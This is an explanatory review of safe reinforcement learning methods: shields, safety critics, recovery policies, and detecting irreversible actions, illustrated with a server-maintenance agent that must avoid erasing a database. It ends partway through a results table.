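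Brorholt and colleagues use a robust shield by default, but on 5% of steps the agent explores by picking at random from all available actions, including those the shield blocks. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in antlion and gravity. On the server, picking from all actions would make the agent choose D at random on 1.25% of steps. It would have about a 72% chance of running D at least once within 100 commands, even if the shield had correctly blocked D from the start.

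Brorholt and colleagues can tolerate such failures because they assume that every episode restarts from the same initial state, so an agent that crashes into the gravity well gets another attempt. They aim to keep the number of failures during training low, which makes sense when each failure is harmful but bearable.

Caution doesn't always make the final policy safer. In the aircraft task, the robust shield sometimes kept the agent on an imperfect route that the agent had tried often, because there was too little data to certify better ones.

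Old records can replace some of the dangerous tries. Galesloot and colleagues use them to improve on an existing policy. In a maze with two randomly moving ghosts, the average result for the worst 1% of their shielded runs was better than the average for all unshielded runs. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on few records almost always avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Records help only with actions that somebody has already taken. A robust shield keeps D blocked if careful administrators never ran it, but it also blocks any useful command they never ran that might be dangerous.

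### When the agent doesn't know what is possible

The adaptive method relies on the transition graph to rule out some results before the first try. Without the graph, no number of tries can prove that a command never erases the database. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability, p_min. Roderick and colleagues made a similar assumption for their analogies.

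The rule is to add up the lower ends of the intervals for every next state observed so far. If the total exceeds 1 − p_min and the intervals are right, no other next state is possible. Suppose there are 1,000 states and four commands, and one command has always led from one state to the same next state. With no graph, there are 4 million conceivable transitions, and all their intervals have to be right at once with 95% confidence. The agent then needs about 1,880 tries of this command in this state if p_min is 1%, and about 189,000 if p_min is 0.01%.

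Setting p_min too high is dangerous. A command that erases the database once in 10,000 runs has an 83% chance of running 1,880 times without erasing it. If it does, and p_min is set at 1%, the shield would treat erasure as impossible.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect all their data before the agent starts to learn, taking up to 20,000 samples of each action in each state from a simulator. The resulting shield keeps the agent's risk within the limit, with the chosen confidence, during training and use. It offers no protection while they collect the data, so the method needs a simulator or old records.

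The robust shields were tested in six simulated tasks: managing a media buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, playing Pacman, and a variant of each. A comparison shield that treated observed frequencies as exact probabilities often broke the safety requirement when it had small or moderate amounts of data. The robust shields met the requirement whenever there were enough data to build them, and their rewards approached those of a fully informed shield as the number of samples increased. But each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and the strictest task required 99% safety. A policy that failed 5% of the time would have almost a 50% chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure, so the proof is stronger evidence than these tests.

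### Small risks that add up

A shield that checks each action separately, like any per-step guarantee, does not limit the total risk over many actions. If the limit is 5% per action, the shield will let the agent run a command with a 4% chance of destroying the data as often as it chooses, and after 20 runs the chance of having lost the data is about 56%. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable.

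Keeping a record of past risk doesn't fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both enforce the limit on every policy and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a job goes with equal probability to one of two servers, each with a shortcut that loses the data 2% of the time, and the total risk must not exceed 1%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one server is safe, with a total risk of 1%, but a policy that takes it on both has a risk of 2%. When the agent reaches the first server and chooses the shortcut, the shield cannot distinguish between these policies, because the difference depends on what the agent would have done on the other server.

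Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by making the agent commit in advance. Their shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure still allowed. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed the current one. In the example, the agent could assign 2% to the first server and 0% to the second, so the shield would allow the shortcut on the first and block it on the second. They prove that, with these commitments, every policy the shield allows is safe and the agent gives up little or no reward compared with any policy that is safe throughout the intervals.

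### Does a shield have to cost performance?

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent can sometimes be prevented from taking certain actions without earning less reward. Their safety filter works like a post-posed shield, but on the original environment instead of a finite abstraction. They consider the largest set of states within which the agent can stay safe forever. A perfect filter replaces every action that might take the agent out of this set and leaves all other actions unchanged.

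An agent that trains behind a perfect filter never fails. If its learning algorithm converges in ordinary MDPs, it also converges behind the filter. With the filter still in place, the final policy achieves as much long-run reward as the best policy that never fails.

If the filter replaces D with A, the agent's four choices lead to A, B, C and A, so the best available result is the best of A, B and C. The same is true in every state, so the filter removes nothing that a safe policy could use. The result requires a permissive filter because the agent would lose any benefit from restarts if the filter also blocked C.

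The theorem requires that training start inside the safe set, that rewards be bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter change over time. The last condition rules out a software update that alters what a command does. The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) adds that the learning algorithm must still meet its own conditions, such as trying actions often enough, when the filter is in place.

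"Safe" here also means that the probability of failure is exactly zero. The conflict that Heck and colleagues identified then disappears, and a shield can be both safe and fully permissive. But if every restart carries a small risk, a perfect filter has to block all restarts. If every course of action carries some risk, the safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply.

The hardest condition to meet is that a perfect filter must exist. For the server, the filter would have to replace D even if D destroyed only the key and left everything running. Somebody still has to obtain the knowledge this requires, although the theorem shows that enforcing it does not lower final performance.

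Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle a track without hitting walls or pillars. The first filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was still safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than an unfiltered agent or Constrained Policy Optimization had. The second filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as the unfiltered agent's.

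The fallback policy had trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 steps for the tasks. The second filter also needs a simulator while the car is driving, to test each action before the car takes it. An agent on a live server would need an accurate copy of the server both to train the fallback policy and to test actions.

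## Can a shield be learned from failures, and how many does it take?

A shield can learn what to block from the agent's own failures, but it is supposed to prevent those failures. Until somebody has run D, the logs contain no example of a missing database, so a program trained on them has no basis for rating D worse than A. The examples have to come from failures that the agent survives, a simulator, old records, or warning signs that usually come before a failure.

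Researchers use such examples in two main ways. Some condense the logs into a compact model of the environment and build a shield from it. Others train a safety critic, a function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure, and veto actions with high estimates.

### Shields from logged runs

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) use automata learning to build their model while the agent trains. Their algorithm first arranges all logged runs in a tree, in which each path from the root is one sequence of commands and results. It then merges points in the tree from which the same commands seem to lead to the same results.

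Suppose the maintenance agent is practising on a test server that the administrators can rebuild. In one run it used A, then B, then D, and lost the test database. In other runs it started with B, and the server then behaved just as it had after A and B. The algorithm merges the two situations into one state, so the shield blocks D after B alone, although the agent has never tried D there.

The standard algorithm, RPNI, merges any two points unless the logs contradict the merger. Early in training, the logs rule out few mergers, so the shield can block harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if a long enough stretch of matching behaviour supports it. They also treat untried actions as safe, because the agent couldn't explore otherwise.

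As a result, the shield allows D until D has done harm at least once. Waga and colleagues prove safety only in the limit, after the agent has explored every action the shield still allows, in runs long enough to cover every state. The proof also assumes that the server always responds the same way to the same command and outside events, such as incoming orders, and that the agent can observe those events.

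Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, drop this last requirement. Their algorithm merges points whose futures show no significant difference in a statistical test, then turns the logged frequencies into probabilities to produce an MDP. They use the MDP to calculate each action's chance of staying safe over the next two steps. The shield blocks an action if this chance is less than 95% of the best available action's. After every 1,000 episodes, they learn a new model and build a new shield. During training, they assume that an untried action leaves safety unchanged, but for the final shield they assume that it causes a failure.

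A person still has to choose which features of the environment the model includes. Tappler and colleagues tested their method on grids with pits and slippery ground, and the model's inputs were the terrain type and whether each neighbouring square contained a pit. The agent could already see the pits, so it mostly had to learn where it might slip. A server agent would have similar help only if someone had thought to log whether the backup disk was attached.

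### How a safety critic works

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic on nothing more than a signal I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic's estimate Q(s, a) follows a Bellman update, which calculates the risk of one action from the risk of the next:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy takes there, and γ is a discount factor.

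Suppose resizing a disk damages the database's index 20% of the time, and the agent's usual next command destroys the data half the time when the index is damaged. Everything else is safe, and γ is 0.99. Once the critic has enough examples of these losses, it gives the usual command on a damaged index a risk of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and resizing a risk of 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.495, or about 9.8%. The critic vetoes the resize if the risk limit is 5% and allows it if the limit is 10%.

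The critic's estimate of an action's danger depends on what the agent does afterwards. For example, resizing would be harmless if the agent always repaired the index first. A critic that learns from an early, reckless policy will therefore rate cautious actions as dangerous, because reckless actions followed them. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on runs in which its own vetoes already apply. During this training, they choose actions that score just below the limit, since these are the most informative about where the limit should be.

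In use, the agent draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the limit, and picks among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. For the robots in the experiments, this was usually an action that steadied the robot and earned little reward.

As in a discounted cost budget, discounting understates harm that comes late. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain but 230 steps away has an estimated risk just below 10%, so a critic with a 10% limit would allow the action that causes it.

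Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries in later training keeps its discounted risk within the limit, under four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exact for every state and action it has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the limit.
- The critic's training data cover every state and action that the agent meets later.
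- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.

These assumptions apply only to the proof, not to the experiments. The first removes most of the problem, and the second excludes rare dangers, such as a command that erases the data once in 10,000 runs.

### Adding a conservative bias

A new critic has seen few failures and may badly underestimate the risk. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, push the estimates upwards during training. Let y be the value that the Bellman update gives for an action. The critic minimises

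½ E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ] + α ( E_data[ Q(s, a) ] − E_policy[ Q(s, a) ] ).

The first part pulls the estimate towards y. The second lowers it for actions that are common in the data and raises it for actions that the current policy favours, with a strength set by α. For a critic that stores each value separately in a table, the minimum is at

Q(s, a) = y + α ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 ),

where π(a|s) is the share of the policy's choices that go to action a, and β(a|s) is its share of the data.

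Suppose α is 0.01 and the policy has just begun choosing a command 20% of the time, although it makes up only 2% of the logs. The bias is then 0.01 × (10 − 1) = 0.09. If y is 4%, the critic's estimate is 13%, and a 10% limit blocks the command. The bias in effect lowers this command's limit on y from 10% to 1%. But if a command makes up 10% of the logs and 5% of the policy's choices, the estimate is half a percentage point below y. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the actions the policy is about to choose, but it can underestimate the risk of individual actions.

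Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tighten the limit after failures. They set it to (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the failure rate they accept and V is the rate in the previous batch of episodes. If V exceeds χ, the limit is negative, so no action can meet it, and the agent takes the least risky of 100 candidate actions.

With high probability, the failure rate of each new policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2κ) · γ · m / (1 − γ)².

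In this bound ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the average overestimate, κ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and m is the largest amount by which the new policy can change the risk in any state. The last term can be very large: with γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and m = 0.001 it is 1.4, while a failure rate can't exceed 1. Δ would have to reach 0.014 just to cancel it. The formula is more useful for showing why conservatism and small policy updates help than for certifying a particular robot.

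### Recovery policies and early warnings

When an action is vetoed, the agent still needs another action to take. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses a second policy to choose it. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward, and the recovery policy takes over when a violation becomes likely and steers the agent back to safety. Before the task policy starts learning, the method uses offline data to learn where violations occur.

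Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out a further problem with signals that appear only when the agent fails. As the agent becomes safer, it stops receiving these signals and loses the information that keeps it safe. Their agent instead learns from a safety index that rises before anything goes wrong. For avoiding collisions, the index combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach.

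For the server room, where headroom must stay at 1 or more, a simple version of the index would be 1 minus the headroom, minus twice the rate at which headroom is changing. Any value above 0 counts as a warning. If headroom is 4 and steady, the index is −3. If headroom is 4 but falling by 2 units a minute, the index is 1 − 4 + 4 = 1, which warns the agent while the processors are still well within their limit. The agent learns how each action changes the index, and its training penalises actions that let the index rise above 0 or fail to lower it when it is already high.

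This reduces the need for failures, but the designer has to know which measurements give a warning and how to combine them. Waga and colleagues made a similar choice in a car-racing task. They wanted to prevent the car from leaving the road and spinning indefinitely, but they built the shield from instances of the car staying off the road for several steps, which happens more often and is harmless by itself.

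### How many failures did these methods prevent?

The table shows results from 2020 to 2022, all from simulations.

| Method | Task | Compared with | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waga and colleagues | Car racing | No shield | 77% fewer episodes with endless spins |
| Waga and colleagues | Two robots on a small grid | No shield | 5,623 episodes with a collision, down from 6,996 |
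| Srinivasan and colleagues | Four-legged robot learning to run faster | Same learner without a critic | Falls about 5% of the time, against three times as often |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Five navigation and robot tasks | Earlier safe exploration methods | Failure rate up to 50% lower |
| Ma and colleagues | Four navigation tasks | Constrained Policy Optimization and two similar methods | A few violations early on, then none; the others never reached zero |

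All of these agents failed while learning. Srinivasan and colleagues' figures leave out the failures in an earlier training phase, in which the critic learned what a fall looks like. Bharadhwaj and colleagues recorded quite a few failures even when they set the acceptable rate to zero, and they attribute these to the critic's early errors. In their tests, the failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen threshold.

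*Recovery RL* reports trading off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

The shield's benefit varied greatly between tasks. In Tappler and colleagues' larger zigzag grids, where the direct route passes close to pits, shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as many. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest zigzag grids or in grids whose pits lay further from the best route. Even where the shield helped, shielded agents at first fell into a pit in nearly every episode.

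A learned shield can also block useful exploration. In Waga and colleagues' taxi task, the final policy was safe in every test episode, compared with 57% without a shield. But in their two-robot grid, the final policy was safe in only 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield.

Later work mostly uses failures recorded before live training. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), the most successful methods now use offline data to learn a safe set before the agent goes online. The paper finds that agents need enough demonstrations to learn well, and that the data must balance variety against good performance.

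The 2026 methods described earlier, such as SOOPER and Brorholt and colleagues' interval-based shield, keep risk near a chosen level better than the early critics do. But they need more information at the start. SOOPER needs a conservative policy, and the shield needs a list of the possible transitions.

### Can a limited number of failures be enough?

An agent that survives its failures may need only a few of them to learn a shield. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) first considers a choice among several actions that don't change the agent's situation. After each action, a signal shows whether the action caused damage.

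If the agent tolerates no damage, it can discard an action the first time that action causes damage. The agent then never discards a safe action, and each unsafe action causes damage exactly once. Castellano and colleagues also count exposure, the number of times the agent uses an unsafe action, whether or not it causes damage. An action that causes damage with probability p has an expected exposure of at most 1/p. If one of four commands causes damage 1% of the time and the agent picks at random, it will run that command 100 times on average, and about 400 commands in total, to find the unsafe one.

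If the agent keeps trying every action it hasn't discarded, it eventually identifies all the unsafe ones with probability 1. However, no fixed number of trials guarantees this, and the agent can't determine when it has found them all. After 400 random commands, for example, it still has a 37% chance of not having found the bad one.

Real systems often have to tolerate some damage. Suppose the operators accept a damage rate of up to 10%. The agent keeps a running score for each command, comparing how well a 10% rate and a 5% rate fit the results so far. Each damaging run adds 0.69 to the score, and each harmless run subtracts 0.05. The agent discards a command when its score reaches 3.0, which takes five uses if the command does damage every time.

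With these settings, a command whose damage rate is above 10% is used at most 146 times on average before the agent discards it. The agent also has up to a 5% chance of wrongly discarding any command with a damage rate of 5% or less. The test gives no guarantee for commands between 5% and 10%. Comparing 10% with 8% instead would narrow this gap, but it would raise the bound on average uses to about 1,180. Castellano and colleagues' work centres on this trade-off, in which the agent has to accept losing some safe actions to find every unsafe one quickly.

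For an MDP, where damage can come later, they use a function B(s, a) that is either 0 or minus infinity. It starts at 0 everywhere. After each action the update is

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′),

where d is 1 if the action caused damage and 0 otherwise. Since log 0 is minus infinity, a single instance of damage marks the action permanently. The mark then spreads backwards to any action that leads to a state where every option carries it. Unlike a safety critic's estimate, it doesn't fade with delay.

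In the example of the destroyed key, suppose the agent can observe that the key is missing, and that the server has some chance of restarting by itself after any command. The keyless state has four commands, and the agent must lose the data once after each of them before the state counts as hopeless. It must then run D once more to see that D leads there, so the method correctly blocks D after five lost databases.

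The theorem for MDPs also assumes that the agent can sample any action in any state, which usually means having a simulator. If every possible transition has probability at least μ, the expected number of samples is at most

(L + 1) · (|S||A| / μ) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(|S||A|)),

where L is the longest delay before damage may appear. With 1,000 states, four commands, μ = 1% and a delay of one step, this comes to about 7.1 million. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose.

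A shield that tolerates no risk can leave the agent with no allowed actions. In one test, on a 15 × 15 grid with holes, 40% of moves went in a random direction, so every square carried some chance of an eventual fall. After about 10,000 samples, the algorithm had correctly marked the entire grid as unsafe.

### When the agent knows no safe action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) works out how much harm is unavoidable when the agent starts without knowing any safe action. Each state s has a danger level c(s), which the agent observes with noise when it arrives. If the level exceeds a limit τ, the excess c(s) − τ counts as a violation. Safe steps can't offset unsafe ones the way they can under a budget for average cost.

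Their agent begins by treating every action as safe. In each episode it marks the states that its readings show to be dangerous, then works backwards, marking any state in which every known action might lead to a marked one. It plans only among the remaining actions. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the total violation over T steps is at most on the order of

√(ST) + S²AH²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The second term covers surprises. An action can lead somewhere the agent has never seen it lead, and the plan may then fail for the rest of the episode. This can happen at most S²AH times, with a violation of at most H each time. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the second term is 40,000 and the first reaches about 3,200 after a million steps. The average violation per step shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing.

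Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better over long periods. Any algorithm whose regret stays low in every environment has a total violation at least proportional to √(ST) in some environment. The difficulty comes from states that are only slightly too dangerous. When a state exceeds the limit by a small amount g, the agent needs about 1/g² noisy readings to recognise it. Each reading adds g to the total violation, so recognising the state adds about 1/g, which grows as g shrinks. With S states and T steps, the worst case is an excess of about √(S/T) per state, which gives the √(ST) total.

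If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed gap G, the first term becomes S/G and no longer grows with time. Erasing a database is this kind of danger, since one observation is enough to recognise it. The agent's total violation then levels off, but above zero, because an agent that knows nothing has to enter some dangerous states to learn that they are dangerous. The bound also assumes that a new episode begins after each mistake, so it applies to erasing databases only if somebody replaces them each time.

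### Failures in a cheaper place

If failures are necessary, the agent can have them where they do little harm. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, first let an agent collide freely with a moving obstacle on a 10 × 10 grid. They labelled the states that led to a collision within two steps and trained a classifier to recognise them, with 92% accuracy. They then used the classifier on three larger grids with different layouts. Whenever it classified a state as dangerous, a hand-written policy took over and either waited or stepped out of the obstacle's path.

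The share of training episodes that ended in a collision fell from 13–29% to 3–6% with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and from 9–17% to 1–3% with SARSA, another standard algorithm. Some of this gain may come from the hand-written policy itself, which could wait in place when the ordinary agents could not. Even in the best case, the agent collided about 18 times in 2,000 episodes.

Srinivasan and colleagues' method also relies on transfer. The four-legged robot learned to run at 0.3 metres a second in a phase where falls didn't matter, then at 0.4 metres a second with the critic vetoing actions. In one variant they increased the friction under the robot's feet for the second phase, and the method still worked.

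But the proof doesn't hold after such changes, because it requires the critic's estimates to be right in the new environment, and they describe the one in which it trained. The error can be large even when the two environments are nearly identical. If the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most 0.1 percentage points in total at each step, the chance of failure within 100 steps can differ by up to 10 percentage points. A command that the critic correctly rates at 2% risk on the test server could then have a risk of up to 12% on the live one. Over 1,000 steps, the limit on the difference rises to 100 percentage points, so the estimate would guarantee nothing.

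More practice in a test environment doesn't reveal dangers that exist only in the live one. Suppose a command reorganises a table by making a temporary copy of it. The test server has a small database and plenty of free space, so the command works in all 10,000 test runs. The live database takes up most of its disk, so the copy fills the remaining space and corrupts the data. Each successful test run increases confidence in the critic's estimate without making it more accurate for the live database. Roderick and colleagues' analogies avoid the problem by requiring a known limit on how much the two environments differ, which somebody has to supply from outside knowledge.

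The training data may also fail to cover what the agent meets later. If the live server has a command that doesn't exist on the test server, the critic has no relevant data on it, but a neural network will still output an estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such unfamiliar inputs to future work.

### When the first failure is fatal

On a single live server with no test copy, none of these methods can discover safely that D is dangerous. Waga and colleagues' shield allows D because nobody has tried it, and Xiong and colleagues' agent initially assumes D is safe. Castellano and colleagues' simplest rule lets each unsafe command do damage exactly once, which is unacceptable on a live server. Tappler and colleagues' final shield would block D, but if the agent had tried only A and B so far, it would also block C, and the server would never be restarted.

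Other companies' failures can help an agent learn a shield. If 1,000 companies run the same agent on similar servers and share their logs immediately, the first company to lose its database can protect the other 999. But if all 1,000 agents begin at the same moment with a randomly chosen command, about 250 databases are lost before anybody has a log to share. A cautious operator would start with one server and wait until it has restarted at least once before starting the others, though one company would still have to risk its server by going first.

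An agent on a single server can learn from early warnings instead of some failures, but only when the danger develops gradually and somebody has thought to measure it. The processors' headroom falls before they overheat, but the server's readings don't change before D erases the database. The agent also gets plenty of harmless experience with permanent change, because it permanently deletes the temporary files each time it runs A. Methods that estimate reversibility are meant to learn from ordinary experience like this.

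## Can an agent recognise an irreversible step before taking it?

An agent with no examples of disaster can still check whether it could get back from the state an action would lead to. This check needs no danger labels, because the agent can use its own records of which states it has returned to. Once an agent enters a trap, nothing it does can restore its long-run value, so a state with a path back to safety cannot be a trap. Some irreversible actions are harmless, so a return test may rule out safe actions, but it won't allow a trap as long as the agent is right about the way back.

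### Exploring only with a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel turned this idea into a condition on policies. Their agent starts in a home state s₀ with a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. At some random moment T, somebody recalls it. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[ probability of reaching s₀ from S_T ] ≥ δ,

where S_T is the agent's state at the recall and the average runs over the whole belief. Here δ is the chance of success, so a higher δ is safer.

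The agent needs a single return policy that works across all the environments it considers possible. Suppose command U reverses a database migration on half of all servers, command L reverses it on the other half, and the wrong command destroys the data. The migration is always reversible, but an agent that doesn't know which kind of server it is on will choose the right command only half the time.

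Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3SAT in the agent's route home. The agent has to pass a series of gates, each with three doors. Each door opens only if a particular hidden setting is on, or only if it is off. One setting can control doors at many gates. The agent considers all combinations of settings equally likely. It has some chance of getting home only if at least one combination opens a door at every gate, and finding out whether such a combination exists is 3SAT. With 50 settings there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

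Their algorithm therefore searches a smaller set of policies that it can prove safe. It replaces the belief with a single average MDP and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that a restore command works on its server. In the average MDP, the command works on 80% of attempts, so an agent that keeps trying always gets back eventually. But the real command either always works on this server or never does, so the true chance of getting back is 80%. The algorithm subtracts 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. In the average MDP, the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimate falls from 100% to 60%. This is safely below the true 80%, but an agent that required a 70% chance would reject an acceptable step.

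The algorithm then plans in two stages. It first calculates the best return policy and a lower bound on that policy's chance of success from each state. It then looks for the policy that explores most while keeping the average of this bound at the moment of recall, minus a similar penalty for the outward journey, at or above δ. Both stages are standard problems with efficient solutions.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method with a simulated rover on a real 2 km by 1 km height map of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°. The table shows how much 15,000 steps reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

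| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much. A rover that required 98% but used the average MDP without the penalty did as badly as the unrestricted one. A rover that required 100% could not explore at all.

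These figures measure what the rovers learned in one area, not how often rovers get stuck. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the current state as the new home, so the 98% applies to each plan separately, and the risk can build up over a long journey.

The rover also began with satellite measurements of the whole area, which gave it some information about slopes it had never driven on. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this kind of link between seen and unseen states critical for safety. On the server, someone would have to give the agent a belief that connects D to commands it already understands.

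### Learning from the order of events

An agent without such a belief can look for irreversible steps in its own logs. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a function to increase over time along recorded runs. In a small grid world where an agent moved at random and broke vases, the function jumped each time a vase broke and stayed level when the agent only moved around.

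Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, identify irreversible steps by training a neural network to tell which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. If the network assigns a high probability to s coming before s′, they treat the step from s to s′ as irreversible. An action's score is the estimated probability that the old state comes after the new one, among runs that contain both. A score near 0.5 means that the two states have no fixed order, and a score near 0 means that the agent rarely returns to the old state.

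This score is provably at least half the probability that the agent's usual policy returns to the old state. If an action scores 0.05, the agent returns at most 10% of the time. But a high score doesn't prove that a return is possible, and a low one may only mean that the usual policy rarely goes back.

They assume that the agent takes every action in every state with probability at least ρ, so that a low enough score can rule out a way back under every policy. Any action that the agent could undo with certainty within K steps then scores at least ρᴷ/2. Suppose the maintenance agent picks one of its four commands at random on 10% of steps, so that ρ is 2.5%. A score can then rule out a three-command undo only if it is below about 8 in a million, and a neural network's estimates are unlikely to be nearly that precise.

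Grinsztajn and colleagues use the scores in two ways. Reversibility-Aware Exploration (RAE) lowers the reward for steps that seem hard to reverse. Reversibility-Aware Control (RAC) rejects any action that scores below a threshold and samples another from the policy.

- **Pole balancing:** They trained RAC on random runs that lasted 20 steps on average. With RAC rejecting its worst choices, a random policy could then keep a pole upright seemingly without limit, in episodes of up to 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.
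- **Grass:** An agent had to reach a goal without walking on grass, which it spoiled permanently. With a threshold of 0.2, RAC prevented all damage during training, although the agent learned more slowly.
- **Sokoban:** In this puzzle game, a player can push boxes but not pull them. An agent with RAE consistently solved all 1,000 test levels and did better than the same agent without it.

The grass result does not count the damage done while collecting the training data. The network learned from the runs of a random policy, which must have trampled some grass for the network to learn that the damage was permanent.

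Event order can also be predictable when a step is easy to undo. Suppose the maintenance agent begins every run with detailed logging off, switches it on to diagnose a fault and leaves it on until the run ends. One command would switch it off, but the agent has never had a reason to use it. In 1,000 runs, "logging off" always comes before "logging on", so switching logging on scores close to 0 and RAC blocks it. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge this danger and rely on the agent's policy to keep changing and stay somewhat random. But with ρ at 2.5%, their result only guarantees a score of at least 1.25% for a step that can be undone in one action, far below the 20% threshold.

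Clocks can cause the same mistake. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the agent's observations, their function came to depend on it and rose at every step, although most of the jumps for broken vases remained visible. A server's observations include many clocks, such as timestamps, version numbers and growing log files, which somebody has to remove first.

Mistaking an irreversible step for a reversible one is more dangerous than the opposite error. Rahaman and colleagues mention kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In records of a repairer's work, broken vases come before whole ones, so broken vases appear to become whole over time. Similarly, suppose every new server starts empty until an administrator imports a database from a backup. A network whose only input is whether a database is present would learn that missing databases come back. It would give D a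 high score, even though D also erases the backups.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, tested a simpler measure. They counted how often an agent returned to a state within a few steps and penalised actions with low counts. In a toy task beside a cliff, the penalty alone raised falls per episode from 2.21 to 2.38. Letting the agent undo bad steps cut falls to 0.004, but this assumes that every step can be undone.

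### Labels from a person

A person can supply some of the information missing from the logs. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state irreversible if the agent cannot get back from it to its starting states without help. Every state that follows an irreversible one in a run must also be irreversible, so a person can find the first by binary search, checking the middle of the run and then the middle of whichever half contains the change. For a run of 10,000 commands, this takes about 14 labels instead of 10,000.

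The PAINT method trains a classifier on a person's labels of which states are reversible, and gives any action that leads to an irreversible state a lower value than any ordinary outcome. When the classifier puts the chance that the current state is reversible below 50%, the agent asks for a reset. The person then resets the environment and labels the states visited since the previous reset.

In a simulated maze, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 steps, while earlier methods needed one per step. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm, which could drop a mug or a peg out of reach, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps.

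Binary search can also trace delayed danger to its cause. Suppose command 4,000, D, destroys the decryption key, but the data become unreadable only at a restart 2,000 commands later. If the labeller knows to check for the key, the search finds D rather than the restart. But if the labeller sees a healthy server at command 5,000 and calls that state reversible, the search also mislabels the 1,000 states before it.

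Xie and colleagues say that the agent will inevitably enter irreversible states while exploring. Their method, PAINT, recognises an irreversible step in advance only after similar steps have gone wrong, and it needs someone who can undo the damage.

### Planning the return in a simulator

With a simulator, an agent can look for the way back before it moves. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, built a shield called SAVMPC that does this at every step:

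1. The policy proposes an action, and the simulator predicts the next state.
2. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the simulator, looking for one that leads back to within a small distance of the current state.
3. If it finds one, the agent takes the action and stores the return plan.
4. If it doesn't, the policy proposes another action. After a fixed number of failures, the agent abandons the run and can follow its stored plans back to the start.

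The agent needs a safe starting state and a simulator that correctly predicts the single outcome of each action. It doesn't need a description of the dangers, but the method assumes that no unsafe state has a path back to a safe one. So if the agent starts in a safe state and each later state has a path back to the one before, every state it visits is safe.

Pflueger and Everett compared SAVMPC with other methods on two simulated tasks. The oracle in the table is a shield that knows exactly which states are unsafe.

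| Method | Pole balancing: episodes with a violation | Driving around a sinkhole: episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 77.3% | 4.6% |
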